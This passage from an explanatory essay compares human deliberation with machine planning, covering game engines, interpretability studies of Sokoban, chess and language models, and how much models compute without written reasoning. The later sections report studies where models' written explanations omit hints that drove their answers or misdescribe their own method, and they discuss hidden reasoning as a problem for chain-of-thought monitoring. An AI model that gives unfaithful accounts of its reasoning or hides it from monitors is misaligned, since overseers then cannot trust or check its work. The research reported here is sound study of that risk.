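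The record therefore fits Liu and colleagues' view that difficult problems need chains of dependent steps, but it is much harder to reconcile with the claim that those steps must be organised as they are in humans. AlphaZero gradually shifts its simulations among many moves, keeps the results for all of them, and plays the most visited one at the end. It never accepts or rejects a plan as Herd and colleagues' Actor does. Deep Blue divided its candidates among hundreds of chips, and the transformer's runs for different legal moves could all happen at the same time.

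### Whether training only moves the cost

A second objection is that these programs deliberate before the game starts. Someone who played ten games of chess every day for 60 years would play about 219,000, so AlphaZero's 44 million games amount to roughly 200 such lifetimes. Training also adjusted its network 700,000 times. The transformer that plays without search learned from 24 years of Stockfish's searching. On this view, human deliberation lets a mind manage without all that experience.

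The objection is correct about the cost of training, but that cost has been falling. Sokota and colleagues trained Ataraxos for a few thousand dollars, about one five-hundredth of the cost of training DeepNash, and used one-thirtieth as many games. Copying a trained network costs almost nothing, so its owner pays for training once, whereas each new chess master has to learn from the beginning. The network's experience came from self-play and search, so moving the work into training didn't make it any more like human deliberation.

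People do have an advantage when a game is new. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, described 121 simple board games to 238 people and asked them to predict the results before playing. The model that best matched their answers simulates about six games and looks only one move ahead at each turn. Its predictions explained 81% of the variation in people's judgements. Those judgements were also fairly accurate, explaining 62% of the variation in the correct answers for the games the researchers could solve.

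An untrained AlphaZero would play such a game at random, but a program can search a new game without a trained network by playing out many continuations from the rules alone. Collins and colleagues tested a method of this kind. Its evaluations were closer to the correct answers than those of the model that imitates people, but it examined almost 10,000 times as many positions. The need for vast experience is therefore a limitation of amortised computation, and search can make up for some of it by examining many more positions.

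Both methods still need something to practise or search on. Sokota and colleagues limit their conclusion to problems that have a fast and accurate simulator, or for which one can be built. A designer can write down all the rules of Stratego, but the small firm has no such description of its rival and can't enter the market 44 million times to learn how the rival responds. Fixed rules don't guarantee reliable play either, since people have found unusual positions that defeat superhuman Go programs. Few programs have had to deal with opponents who can say anything, though Cicero, which negotiates with people in the board game Diplomacy, is an exception.

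## The case that capable systems come to resemble human reasoners

Designers of game programs can use almost any method that wins, but they might have much less choice when building a system that must cope with every kind of situation. Some researchers therefore think that any system that becomes capable enough will develop an organisation similar to that of human reasoning, which would partly settle whether machines must reason as people do.

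People who expect capable systems to resemble human reasoners give two reasons. One is that general problem-solving has a common core that every strong system must find. The other is that language models learn to predict what people write and pick up human patterns of thought in the process.

### A common core

Thane Ruthenis defends the common core in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023). Ruthenis argues that the world is too large for any agent to model in full, so an agent has to work with summaries, such as treating a mass of traders as a market or a long series of chess moves as a strategy. Each summary follows its own rules, and an agent can't know in advance which ones it will need, so it must be able to learn and use any of them. People can do this, with pencil and paper if they run out of memory. Ruthenis concludes that any generally capable agent must be general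 "in the exact sense that humans are", and that a system either has this ability or lacks it.

He offers two analogies. Some sets of rules for handling data are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, while rules that fall just short cannot. And a few reasonable requirements for consistent reasoning under uncertainty lead only to the laws of probability.

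Both analogies concern what a system can work out and leave the method open. Rule 110 and a person with a pencil and unlimited paper are both Turing-complete, though they work very differently. The laws of probability can also be followed in different ways. Suppose half the rivals our small firm might face are aggressive, and that 90% of aggressive rivals and 30% of the others cut prices when they hear of a possible entrant. If this rival cuts its prices, the chance that it is aggressive is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. A program could use that formula, or it could simulate 10,000 rivals, find that about 4,500 aggressive ones and 1,500 others cut their prices, and reach 75% by counting. So someone could accept everything Ruthenis says about generality and still expect a machine to weigh a thousand plans at once.

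In a published discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo from September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described intelligence as a search for actions whose results score highly. He said that a difficult problem contains many subproblems, and that training will often find overlapping patterns that solve all of them before it finds a separate solution to each. He gave the example of a system trained to drive red cars well, which would be very close to driving blue cars because the two tasks have so much in common.

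Ngo suggested that people who don't know how human abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that this happens, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that anything that can see can also hear. Ngo also asked about a poet who looks only a few words ahead but still produces a highly polished poem. Yudkowsky replied that "planning is one way to succeed at search", and that the dangers of a search depend more on its strength than on the details of the planning.

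That reply makes his common core much broader than the human organisation. He applied the same description to a cat whose brain changes a little each time it misses a mouse, until stored responses lead it to the mouse with no obvious search as it hunts, which is amortised computation in the terms used here. He also accepted that a "shallow mind" with a vast memory and a deep search might prove a theorem somewhat beyond what humans can prove, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do.

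### Learning from human text

Neither writer thought the language models of the time had the common core. Yudkowsky described GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, as a mass of memorised shallow patterns. Ruthenis imagined them as a tree of ready-made problem-solving modules. If someone tells a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj, it answers 2, although it has probably never seen that name. Ruthenis thinks the model has a prepared slot for variable names and puts the new word into it, without learning a new ability. He admits that it is hard to tell such a model from a generally intelligent one by its answers.

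Chandra Sripada sees a much closer resemblance. He told Carroll, the host of the Mindscape podcast, that language models reproduce several effects psychologists documented in people decades earlier. Models and people both recall the first and last words of a list better than those in the middle. Both have trouble with sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", in which the last word forces the reader to reinterpret the rest. Models that process images also have more trouble picking out a green L among red Ls and green Ts than among red Ls alone. This last effect involves binding colour to shape, and Herd and colleagues cite the difficulty of such binding as a reason for considering plans one at a time.

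Sutton's *What AI is teaching us about the human mind* describes further evidence from Sripada's colleague Richard Lewis at the University of Michigan. Lewis measures which earlier words a transformer retrieves as it processes a sentence. These patterns predict how long people's eyes rest on particular words, although nobody trained the models to predict this. Lewis says researchers are finding "a lot more convergence" than one might expect between minds and AI systems.

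Sripada thinks that many features of human thought result from prediction, which he calls "the mother of all training signals." These features include the division between fast, automatic processing and slower, more controlled processing. If so, a network that learned to predict something other than human writing should develop some of the same features. If the resemblance comes from human text instead, it should be weakest where people write little about how they think.

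Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, warns against the converse mistake of inferring from models' human-like language that humans think as models do. Similar language, he argues, doesn't imply similar cognitive architecture. Frongia, Salis and Lieto (2026) make a related objection to claims about Centaur, a language model that other researchers fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. They argue that human-level performance alone does not show human-like computation. This objection applies less to Lewis's evidence because he examines what happens inside the models. But his work and most of Sripada's examples concern memory, perception and sentence comprehension, so they don't show how a model chooses between plans.

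Text is also an incomplete record of thought. A published business plan lists the reasons for a decision but usually omits most of the alternatives its author briefly considered. Tenenbaum (2026) argues more generally in *Language Is Not All You Need* that intelligence involves far more than language.

### Inner speech as one part of a mind

In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner makes a narrower claim for language models. He doubts that a model trained only to predict text can be a general intelligence by itself. It has learned from millions of authors with different views, which makes it an "agent smoothie" with no stable goals or memories. He suggests using such a model as the inner speech of a larger system, alongside parts for perception, memory and imagination.

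A system that coordinates its parts through a language model acquires a slow, serial bottleneck much like conscious human deliberation, because the model writes one token at a time. Buckner describes a Google robot that worked this way. One component described the scene in words, a language model proposed an action, and another component reported whether the action had succeeded. When the robot could not lift a block and received feedback that the block was too heavy, the language model proposed finding a lighter one.

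The same kind of model can also consider several proposals at once. In the Game of 24, a player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a player can take 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. A program called Tree of Thoughts had GPT-4 generate possible operations and judge which partial results could still lead to 24. It kept up to five candidates at each stage and solved 74% of the puzzles, against 7.3% for GPT-4 alone. Each candidate was a short piece of human-like text, but a designer had decided how many to keep and in what order to explore them.

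Inner speech doesn't seem necessary for human reasoning either. Some people report having almost none. Buckner cites experiments in which these people did worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but showed no significant deficit in switching between tasks. If people can reason without inner speech, a machine that learned from their words has learned from only one of the forms their thinking takes.

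### A network that learned to plan

A network that has never seen human text offers a cleaner test of the common core. In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play Sokoban by rewarding good results, without giving it a simulator of the game or a search procedure. The network still played as if it planned, and it solved more puzzles when it had extra time before moving.

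In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plans inside a network of this design. The network has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it runs through all the layers three times before each move. The researchers trained probes, which are simple formulas for estimating a particular fact from a network's internal activity. One probe was trained to predict, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. Another was trained to do the same for the player's own steps.

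Each probe received only the 32 numbers for one square and had 160 adjustable values, far too few to solve the puzzle itself. It still did much better than a probe given the board directly. The researchers drew the answers for all the squares together, and these answers formed connected paths, most of which led from boxes to targets.

The paths also changed during the network's repeated runs, growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some puzzles, the network first formed an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one because the first was blocked. Making the player stand still for five turns gave the network 15 extra runs, and its plans became more accurate.

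A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the network's plans. They built 200 puzzles in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which the player could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network chose the short route. The researchers then added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and the pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they altered, the player took the long route in 90% to 99% of the player puzzles and pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81% of the box puzzles. Patterns from untrained probes succeeded at most about a third of the time.

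Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. They treated each of its 96 sets of numbers, or channels, as a map of the board and found parts of paths in 59 of them. One channel, for instance, is active on squares from which a box will later move right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier turns reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

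The connections between channels build the plan in a few steps:

1. Squares next to the boxes and targets become active in the channels for promising directions.
2. Each active square activates the next one along the path, either straight ahead or around a corner. If a box is six squares from its target and each end grows by one square at a time, the two ends meet after three rounds instead of six.
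3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another can take its place.
4. When two paths compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections responsible for the last step, both paths stayed active. They also found separate long-term channels that keep plans for later without suppressing them. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, the network can store the second crossing before the first happens.

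The last step is much like settling. But the Sokoban network proposes and evaluates plans through the same spreading activity, whereas Herd and colleagues' model proposes a plan first and evaluates it afterwards. The network also develops plans for several boxes in parallel.

Even the network's preference for short routes works in an unfamiliar way. Training deducted 0.1 points for every move, which favored short routes, but the path channels do not record length. The network tends to choose shorter paths because their two ends meet sooner.

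These results are good evidence for a modest version of the common core. Training on reward alone produced a process that predicts the results of actions, discards bad plans and guides behaviour. But the parallel method may result in large part from the network's design, which applies the same local connections to every square and runs several times per move. That design suits paths that spread across a map. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a different kind of network too, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in any environment. Sokoban also has no opponent, so these results don't show whether a network would learn to plan against one.

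### Looking ahead in chess

In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues reported that a 15-layer chess network from Leela Chess Zero looks ahead within a single forward pass. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek describe the three tests behind this result and repeat them on new positions. All three tests use puzzles with one clearly best line of play and check for signs of the third move in that line, the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

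In one test, Jenner and colleagues changed the position slightly, for example by removing a piece, and ran the network again. They then copied the activity for a single square from the altered run into the original. Copying the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. In another test, they blocked the connection that carries information from that square back to the square where the first move would land, which also made the correct first move much less likely. In the remaining test, they trained a probe to read the third move from the network's activity, and it was right 92% of the time.

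Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work and found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position. Cruz also found evidence that the network considers several possible sequences of moves instead of a single line.

Look-ahead is less surprising here than in Sokoban because this network, like AlphaZero's, was trained on the results of search and may have learned to look ahead by imitating them.

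Sandmann and colleagues also read out the network's top-ranked move after each layer. Playing the moves from the middle layers gives a rating of about 1000 Elo, while playing the final output gives 2268. The network's ranking of the moves has almost nothing in common with its final ranking until the last few layers, whereas a Hopfield network settles much more steadily.

In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer of the network had the correct move but the final output was a different move. About 46% of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The look-ahead was working normally, since all three tests gave results similar to those on puzzles the network solved. In 97% of cases, the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning also rated the position after the correct move better than the position after the chosen move.

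The correct move usually involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that the late layers had learned a preference for safe play. When they adjusted the network's activity to counteract that preference, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The network can therefore find a good plan, have the means to recognise it as good, and still do something else. People sometimes do this too, but the override differs from the rejection in Herd and colleagues' model because the network ends the pass with a different move rather than going back to look for another plan.

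### How a language model adds

Arithmetic is a good test of the argument from human text, because the text contains both the answers and clear instructions for getting them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, with components that each respond to a recognisable pattern. They traced which components led to the answer, then checked their findings by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

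They found two routes working in parallel. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other gets the last digit from the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together the routes give 95, the only number in the estimated range of 88 to 97 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it gave the method taught in school. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The researchers found no sign of this procedure in the model's computation. The model seems to have learned to add from examples of correct answers, and to explain addition from people's explanations.

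Other studies found different mechanisms, which also differ from the method taught in school. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that three open models represent numbers partly as positions on circles and add them by combining angles. On a circle with ten positions, each digit takes up 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues concluded that models combine many rough rules, such as one that activates whenever the answer falls within a certain range.

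Psychologists have often found people giving confident but mistaken accounts of their own choices, so a wrong explanation does not by itself make a model unlike a human. Someone checking a restaurant bill might also combine a rough total with the last digit. But the example shows that a model can learn to describe a human method without using it. The description affects the answer more when the model writes the steps first, because each written digit then feeds into later forward passes. Human text may therefore shape a model's written reasoning much more than the reasoning in its hidden states.

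Sripada described to Carroll an example of planning from the same Anthropic research. After a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model chose "rabbit" as the final word of the next line before writing the rest of it. Lindsey and colleagues found that "habit" was active as a candidate at the same time, and that the line ended with "habit" when they suppressed "rabbit". The model had worked towards a goal, as a human poet might, but with two possible endings active at once. But the researchers said their method produced a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

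### Planning without a layered cortex

Bird and human brains evolved separately for about 320 million years. Most of the human cortex is a folded sheet with six layers, whereas a bird's forebrain consists largely of clusters of cells. For much of the twentieth century, many scientists took this difference as a sign that birds depended mainly on instinct.

In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught ravens to open a box of food with a particular stone. They then took the box away and offered the birds a choice of objects. The ravens usually chose the stone, and prepared successfully for events up to 17 hours away. Critics pointed out that the birds had already learned to associate the stone with food. In 2018, Johan Lind showed that a simulated learner that could not look ahead could produce similar results. The ravens may therefore have been using amortised computation, relying on earlier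 learning instead of planning ahead.

In 2019, Romana Gruber and colleagues made this explanation harder to apply. They gave New Caledonian crows problems that required using one tool to get another, then using the second to get food. The stages were out of sight of one another, so the birds had to remember what was where. The crows could solve such problems while ignoring a tool that was no use for the current step.

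So planning a few steps ahead does not require a layered cortex, but bird and mammal brains differ less than they appear to. Martin Stacho and colleagues reported in 2020 that sensory regions of the pigeon and barn owl forebrain contain repeating columns of connections that resemble those in the cortex. Birds also have basal ganglia with dopamine signals and pathways much like those in mammals. The parts of Herd and colleagues' model that accept plans and learn from reward could therefore work in a crow as well as in a person.

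The experiments also don't show how the crows arrived at their plans. A crow could pick up the same stick whether it imagined one tool at a time or compared them all in parallel. To tell these processes apart, researchers would need to record brain activity while the crows plan, as Rich and Wallis did with monkeys making simple choices.

### What converges and what does not

The table compares the human organisation with the two game-playing networks.

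| Feature | Human organisation | Sokoban network | Chess network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Whatever the person wants | Boxes on targets | Winning the game |
| Look-ahead | Predicts where a plan leads | Marks future steps and pushes | Represents later moves |
| Evaluation | After each proposal | While paths are growing | Within the pass, but later layers can override it |
| Order | One plan, then the next | Forwards and backwards together | Fixed sequence of layers |
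| Plans held at once | One under evaluation | Several | Several sequences |
| Representation | A settled pattern across the cortex | Maps of directions | Information attached to squares |

The first three features follow from the task. A system that chooses actions for their results must have some information about those results and some way to prefer one to another, whether it computes them at the time or learned them earlier. This part of the common-core argument has good support, at least in games that demand planning. The other three features depend more on what the system can compute easily. A network with a separate set of numbers for every square can extend several paths with little extra computation, which a brain that uses the same neurons for every plan cannot do.

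If constraints determine these features, systems with similar constraints should converge further, and there is some evidence that they do. In 2021, Lukas Hahn and colleagues recorded neurons in crows while the birds remembered several coloured squares. As the number of squares increased, the neurons' signals for each one weakened in almost the same way as in monkeys, although the crows were using a brain region without cortical layers. Both animals have to hold several memories in one shared population of neurons. A machine built with the same restriction might consider one plan at a time.

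## How much language models can do without written reasoning

A language model's written reasoning resembles human thinking more than almost anything else a machine produces. If models solved hard problems just as well without it, those problems would not require a visible, human-like train of thought. Much worse results would mean that models need the extra computation that writing provides, though perhaps not as written text.

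### Taking away the text

Researchers ask a model the same questions with and without written reasoning and compare the scores. To keep the model from writing out its reasoning, they switch off its reasoning mode and show it solved examples that go straight from question to answer. They often start the model's reply with "Answer:", so its next token has to be part of the answer.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave models small systems of equations. If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, for example, what is 3da − 79? Someone with a pencil would probably write four lines:

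1. 2 × 51 = 102
2. 102 − 21 = 81
3. 3 × 81 = 243
4. 243 − 79 = 164

DeepSeek V3, an openly available Chinese model, correctly answered 31.1% of 800 arithmetic questions without writing any steps, even though each line of a question needs the result of the line above. A guess would seldom be right, so the model must have done most of the arithmetic behind its correct answers internally.

DeepSeek V3 seems to have worked out 3(2x − 21) − 79 in much the same steps as a person with a pencil, but within a single forward pass. A network could shorten the chain by calculating 6x − 142 instead. Brauer and colleagues examined the model with the logit lens, which shows which token a model would favour if it stopped at a given layer. The intermediate values appeared in order, with the starting numbers in earlier layers and the answer in later ones.

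The model still got more than two thirds of the questions wrong, although each step is easy. So a model can do some serial reasoning without writing it out, but four short steps are enough to make it unreliable.

### Facts that arrive too late

Other tests use facts instead of equations. To give the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, a model has to find the capital, Chandigarh, and then its last letter. Researchers call each step a hop. When answering immediately, DeepSeek V3 got 61% of these two-hop questions right, and Kimi K2, another open Chinese model, got 69%. Three-hop questions are much harder. According to Brauer and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found that Gemini 3 Pro, a leading Google model at the time, got only 18% of his three-hop questions right when it answered immediately.

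A 2024 experiment by Eden Biran and colleagues helps to explain why. They found that models work out the middle fact, such as the name of the capital, in their early layers and use it to find the final answer in later ones. If the middle fact appears too late, too few layers remain to find the answer. When the researchers copied activity from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue, it corrected up to 66% of the answers it had got wrong. Writing "Chandigarh" also gives the model more layers in which to use the fact, because the word enters the next forward pass at the first layer.

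Training can teach a model to do some reasoning steps internally instead of writing them out. In 2024, Yuntian Deng and colleagues first trained models to write out all their steps, then removed the steps a few at a time as training continued. GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers almost perfectly without showing any working. The same method brought a larger model to just over 50% on a standard set of school word problems. Word problems were harder to learn this way, perhaps because each needs its own sequence of steps, while multiplication always follows the same procedure.

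### Answering after a row of dots

A model can also do extra computation without writing any reasoning. Researchers put filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. The filler is the same for every question, so it contains no information about the solution, but the model still does some computation at each token.

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic replaced a model's written reasoning with dots and found that the dots did not help. The next year, Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers could learn to use dots, but only after special training. Newer models benefit from filler text without that training. In Greenblatt's tests, adding a count to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. Repeating the question can also help.

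Brauer and colleagues found similar gains in open models.

| Task | Model | Immediate answer | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a recalled fact | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Add two recalled facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Add two recalled facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 35% |
| Last letter of a recalled name | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Last letter of a recalled name | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
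| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| System of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question had no effect, presumably because the model had no problem to work on yet. Scores rose with longer filler up to a point, then levelled off and eventually fell. A later version, Kimi K2.5, could supply its own filler when told not to reason in words. In the attempts where it did, its score on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

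In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 leading models on four-digit multiplication, chains of five to seven nested arithmetic operations, and counting the variables in a piece of code. They tried 17 kinds of filler, and many models improved, by up to 13 percentage points, but filler helped less than ordinary written reasoning.

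One tested model, Qwen3.5-397B, got 90.6% of the multiplication problems right without filler or written steps but almost none of the nested arithmetic. A computer can multiply the pairs of digits in a four-digit problem at the same time and then add the results, whereas each nested operation needs the result of the one inside it. That difference may explain the gap, although the model may also have seen far more multiplication in training.

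### What the dots add

Filler gives a model more parallel computation but hardly any more serial depth. Every dot goes through the same layers as any other token. If the researchers supply the dots, the computer can process them all at once. If the model writes them itself, it writes them one after another, but a dot is the same whatever the model has worked out, so a dot can't carry a result back to the bottom layer as the word "Chandigarh" can.

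The logit lens supports this account. When DeepSeek V3 solved the equations with 25 filler dots, the intermediate values spread out across the dots but appeared in the same order of layers as without them. Four operations fit easily into the model's 61 layers, so the dots probably help it complete those steps more reliably rather than letting it take many more. In the task of adding two facts, the model had to recall, for example, the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6) and add them. When it failed, both facts were usually present in its internal activity but the sum was missing, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the addition rather than the recall.

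To test whether the model uses what it stores at the dots, Brauer and colleagues took 409 pairs of equation problems with the same arithmetic but different middle values, and copied only the information stored at the dots from one problem to the other. This changed the answer 34.7% of the time. The model gave exactly the other problem's answer in only 6.4% of cases, but that answer rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible tokens. The dots therefore affect the answer through the numbers stored there, though most of the changed answers matched neither problem's.

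Some of the benefit from filler does not come from reasoning about the question. In one experiment, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions from receiving any information about the multiplication problem, and the model still improved. They suggest that filler may change how the model distributes its attention. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and science, where many questions require little multi-step reasoning. Smaller models generally gained more than larger ones. A higher score with filler is therefore weak evidence of hidden reasoning unless researchers also examine the model's internal computation.

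### Better predictors need fewer written steps

Models can also improve at answering directly because their underlying network gets better. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text and code. Developers measure its accuracy by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

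In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that with better pretraining, models have become "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". He gives no measurements, but two months later OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which he co-wrote, reported that lower perplexity and some changes in architecture improve reasoning without written steps. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collected further evidence that a model's perplexity after pretraining correlates strongly with what its finished version can do without written reasoning.

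A plausible reason language models can do some calculation without writing out the steps is that much of what people write gives a conclusion and leaves out the working. To predict that the next number in such a text is 164, a model must either have seen the result before or do the calculation itself. Training on enough text of this kind therefore rewards the model for doing more of the calculation in its layers.

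OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, also by Pachocki, gives the logarithm of perplexity for several models on the company's internal code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the newest model's to a choice among 2.1. This small drop can reflect a large difference in ability, because many tokens in code are easy to predict and most of the remaining improvement has to come from the difficult ones.

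Researchers can measure what a model can do without written reasoning by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written digest, reports draganover's estimate that an internal OpenAI model has a time horizon of about 25 minutes without visible reasoning, with a range of 15 to 50 minutes. If the trend continued, the estimate would reach an hour in 2027.

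Human time is a poor guide to the serial depth a task requires. Someone might need half an hour to check a long list for duplicates, which takes very little depth. A model may also recall a method or fact that a person has to work out. A 25-minute horizon therefore doesn't mean that a forward pass contains 25 minutes' worth of sequential human thought.

Written reasoning remains useful as pretraining improves. Pachocki says in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that it still brings "a drastic increase in capabilities", and that GPT-4 already reasoned in text well enough to justify training models specifically to do so. Better pretraining can therefore improve a model's immediate answers and also make its written reasoning more useful.

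Hidden reasoning may also shorten the text a model needs to write. Raschka makes this argument about GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly repeats some of its layers, in an essay translated in 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*. But he thinks stronger models write less mainly because they make fewer mistakes and so correct themselves less often. Among OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 models, Luna needed 80% more tokens than Sol to perform about as well, although nobody attributes that difference to hidden reasoning. Inc. Russia, a business publication, reports an earlier OpenAI finding that a fairly small model with a long chain of reasoning can sometimes match a more powerful model with a short one, though it uses more computation.

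This resembles the trade-off between training and search in Hex. But in language models the trade-off has so far appeared only between longer and shorter chains of written reasoning, so it doesn't mean a better network could do without the chain entirely.

### Problems of unknown length

Suppose the small firm wants to know who would run out of money first in a price war. It can work out each month's prices from the previous month's, subtract each firm's losses from its cash, and stop when one firm has none left. The calculation could cover three months or thirty, and the firm won't know which until it finishes.

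A forward pass is badly suited to this kind of problem because it has a fixed number of layers. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as a search in which each intermediate result affects both what to do next and when to stop. A model that writes down each month's result can keep calculating until one firm runs out of cash.

Nwadike and colleagues accept that reasoning can be invisible, and point out that Stephen Hawking's loss of speech did not reduce his ability to reason. They favor written steps for practical reasons. Current models have few other ways to vary the length of a computation, and researchers can check what is written. Recurrent depth could provide the extra computation instead.

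Their paper also gives a reason to be cautious when a model immediately produces good answers. A model that has seen three problems of one kind may have to reason through the fourth. After 10,000 such problems, it may recognise the next one as a familiar pattern. Its answer then relies on amortised computation, and its score will overstate how well it would handle a new kind of problem.

None of the tests of equations, facts and arithmetic involved an opponent, either. In a negotiation, the number of reasoning steps needed depends partly on what the other side does, and a plan may need revising after every reply. Even a model that could choose each reply in a single pass would have to store its plan somewhere between replies. It could keep the plan in written text, but Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer had nowhere to keep one.

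### Whether the written steps do the work

The comparison so far assumes that written steps are part of the computation that produces the answer. But the model could reach the answer in some other way and then write the steps to explain it. If so, human-like text would be weak evidence of how the model reasons, as when Claude said it had carried the 1 to add 36 and 59 but had used a different method.

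In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models solved examples in which the correct option was always labelled A. On new questions, the models chose A more often than they otherwise would. They wrote plausible reasons for their choices but almost never mentioned the pattern.

Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a related test that Anthropic ran in 2025. The researchers added a hint to a question and, when it changed the model's answer, checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, so the written reasoning usually left out something that had helped determine the answer.

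An incomplete explanation can still contain steps that affect the model's answer. Suppose a hint says that a professor prefers option C. The model might write three arguments for C without mentioning the professor, then choose C because of those arguments. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps in this way. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed to mention the hint were faithful according to other tests.

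A more direct test is to check whether written reasoning changes the model's answer. Lanham and colleagues found that it did so less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. The model could often answer the science questions from memory, while the algebra problems required calculation, and the written reasoning supplied the intermediate results.

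Studies of models' internal activity have also found both patterns. Baherwani and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Boppana and colleagues, who could sometimes read a model's final answer from its internal activity long before its written reasoning revealed it. In those cases, much of the later text played no part in reaching the answer. Brauer and colleagues, however, found that when DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps for the systems of equations, each intermediate value appeared inside the model just before the model wrote it, so it seems to have calculated the values as it wrote.

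Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, looked for signs that models work out their reasoning before writing it. They trained probes on models' hidden states in a range of tasks and found that the models mostly plan only a short way ahead. A model may have a good idea of its next step but not of the rest of the argument. On problems that need many steps, it has to write the early ones before it can find the later ones.

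## Whether reasoning must follow one thought at a time

A model that writes one step at a time looks much like a person thinking. The idea that people reason one thought at a time combines two claims: that each thought is a settled state, or attractor, and that the mind considers candidates in turn. Machines can separate these features. Some networks settle on many candidates at once, and others carry several options forward without settling on any.

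### The same layers, run twice

Recurrent depth gives a model more dependent steps without making it write more. Boss Zhipin, a Chinese recruitment company, describes a small language model of this kind in *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026). The model has 22 layers, which engineers also call blocks. Each time it predicts a token, it does the following:

1. It runs the numbers for the text so far through blocks 1 to 22, as an ordinary transformer would.
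2. Instead of using the result to choose a token, it sends the result back to block 1.
3. It runs through the same 22 blocks again. The 23rd operation uses the weights of block 1, the 24th uses those of block 2, and so on up to the 44th.
4. It chooses the next token from the final result.

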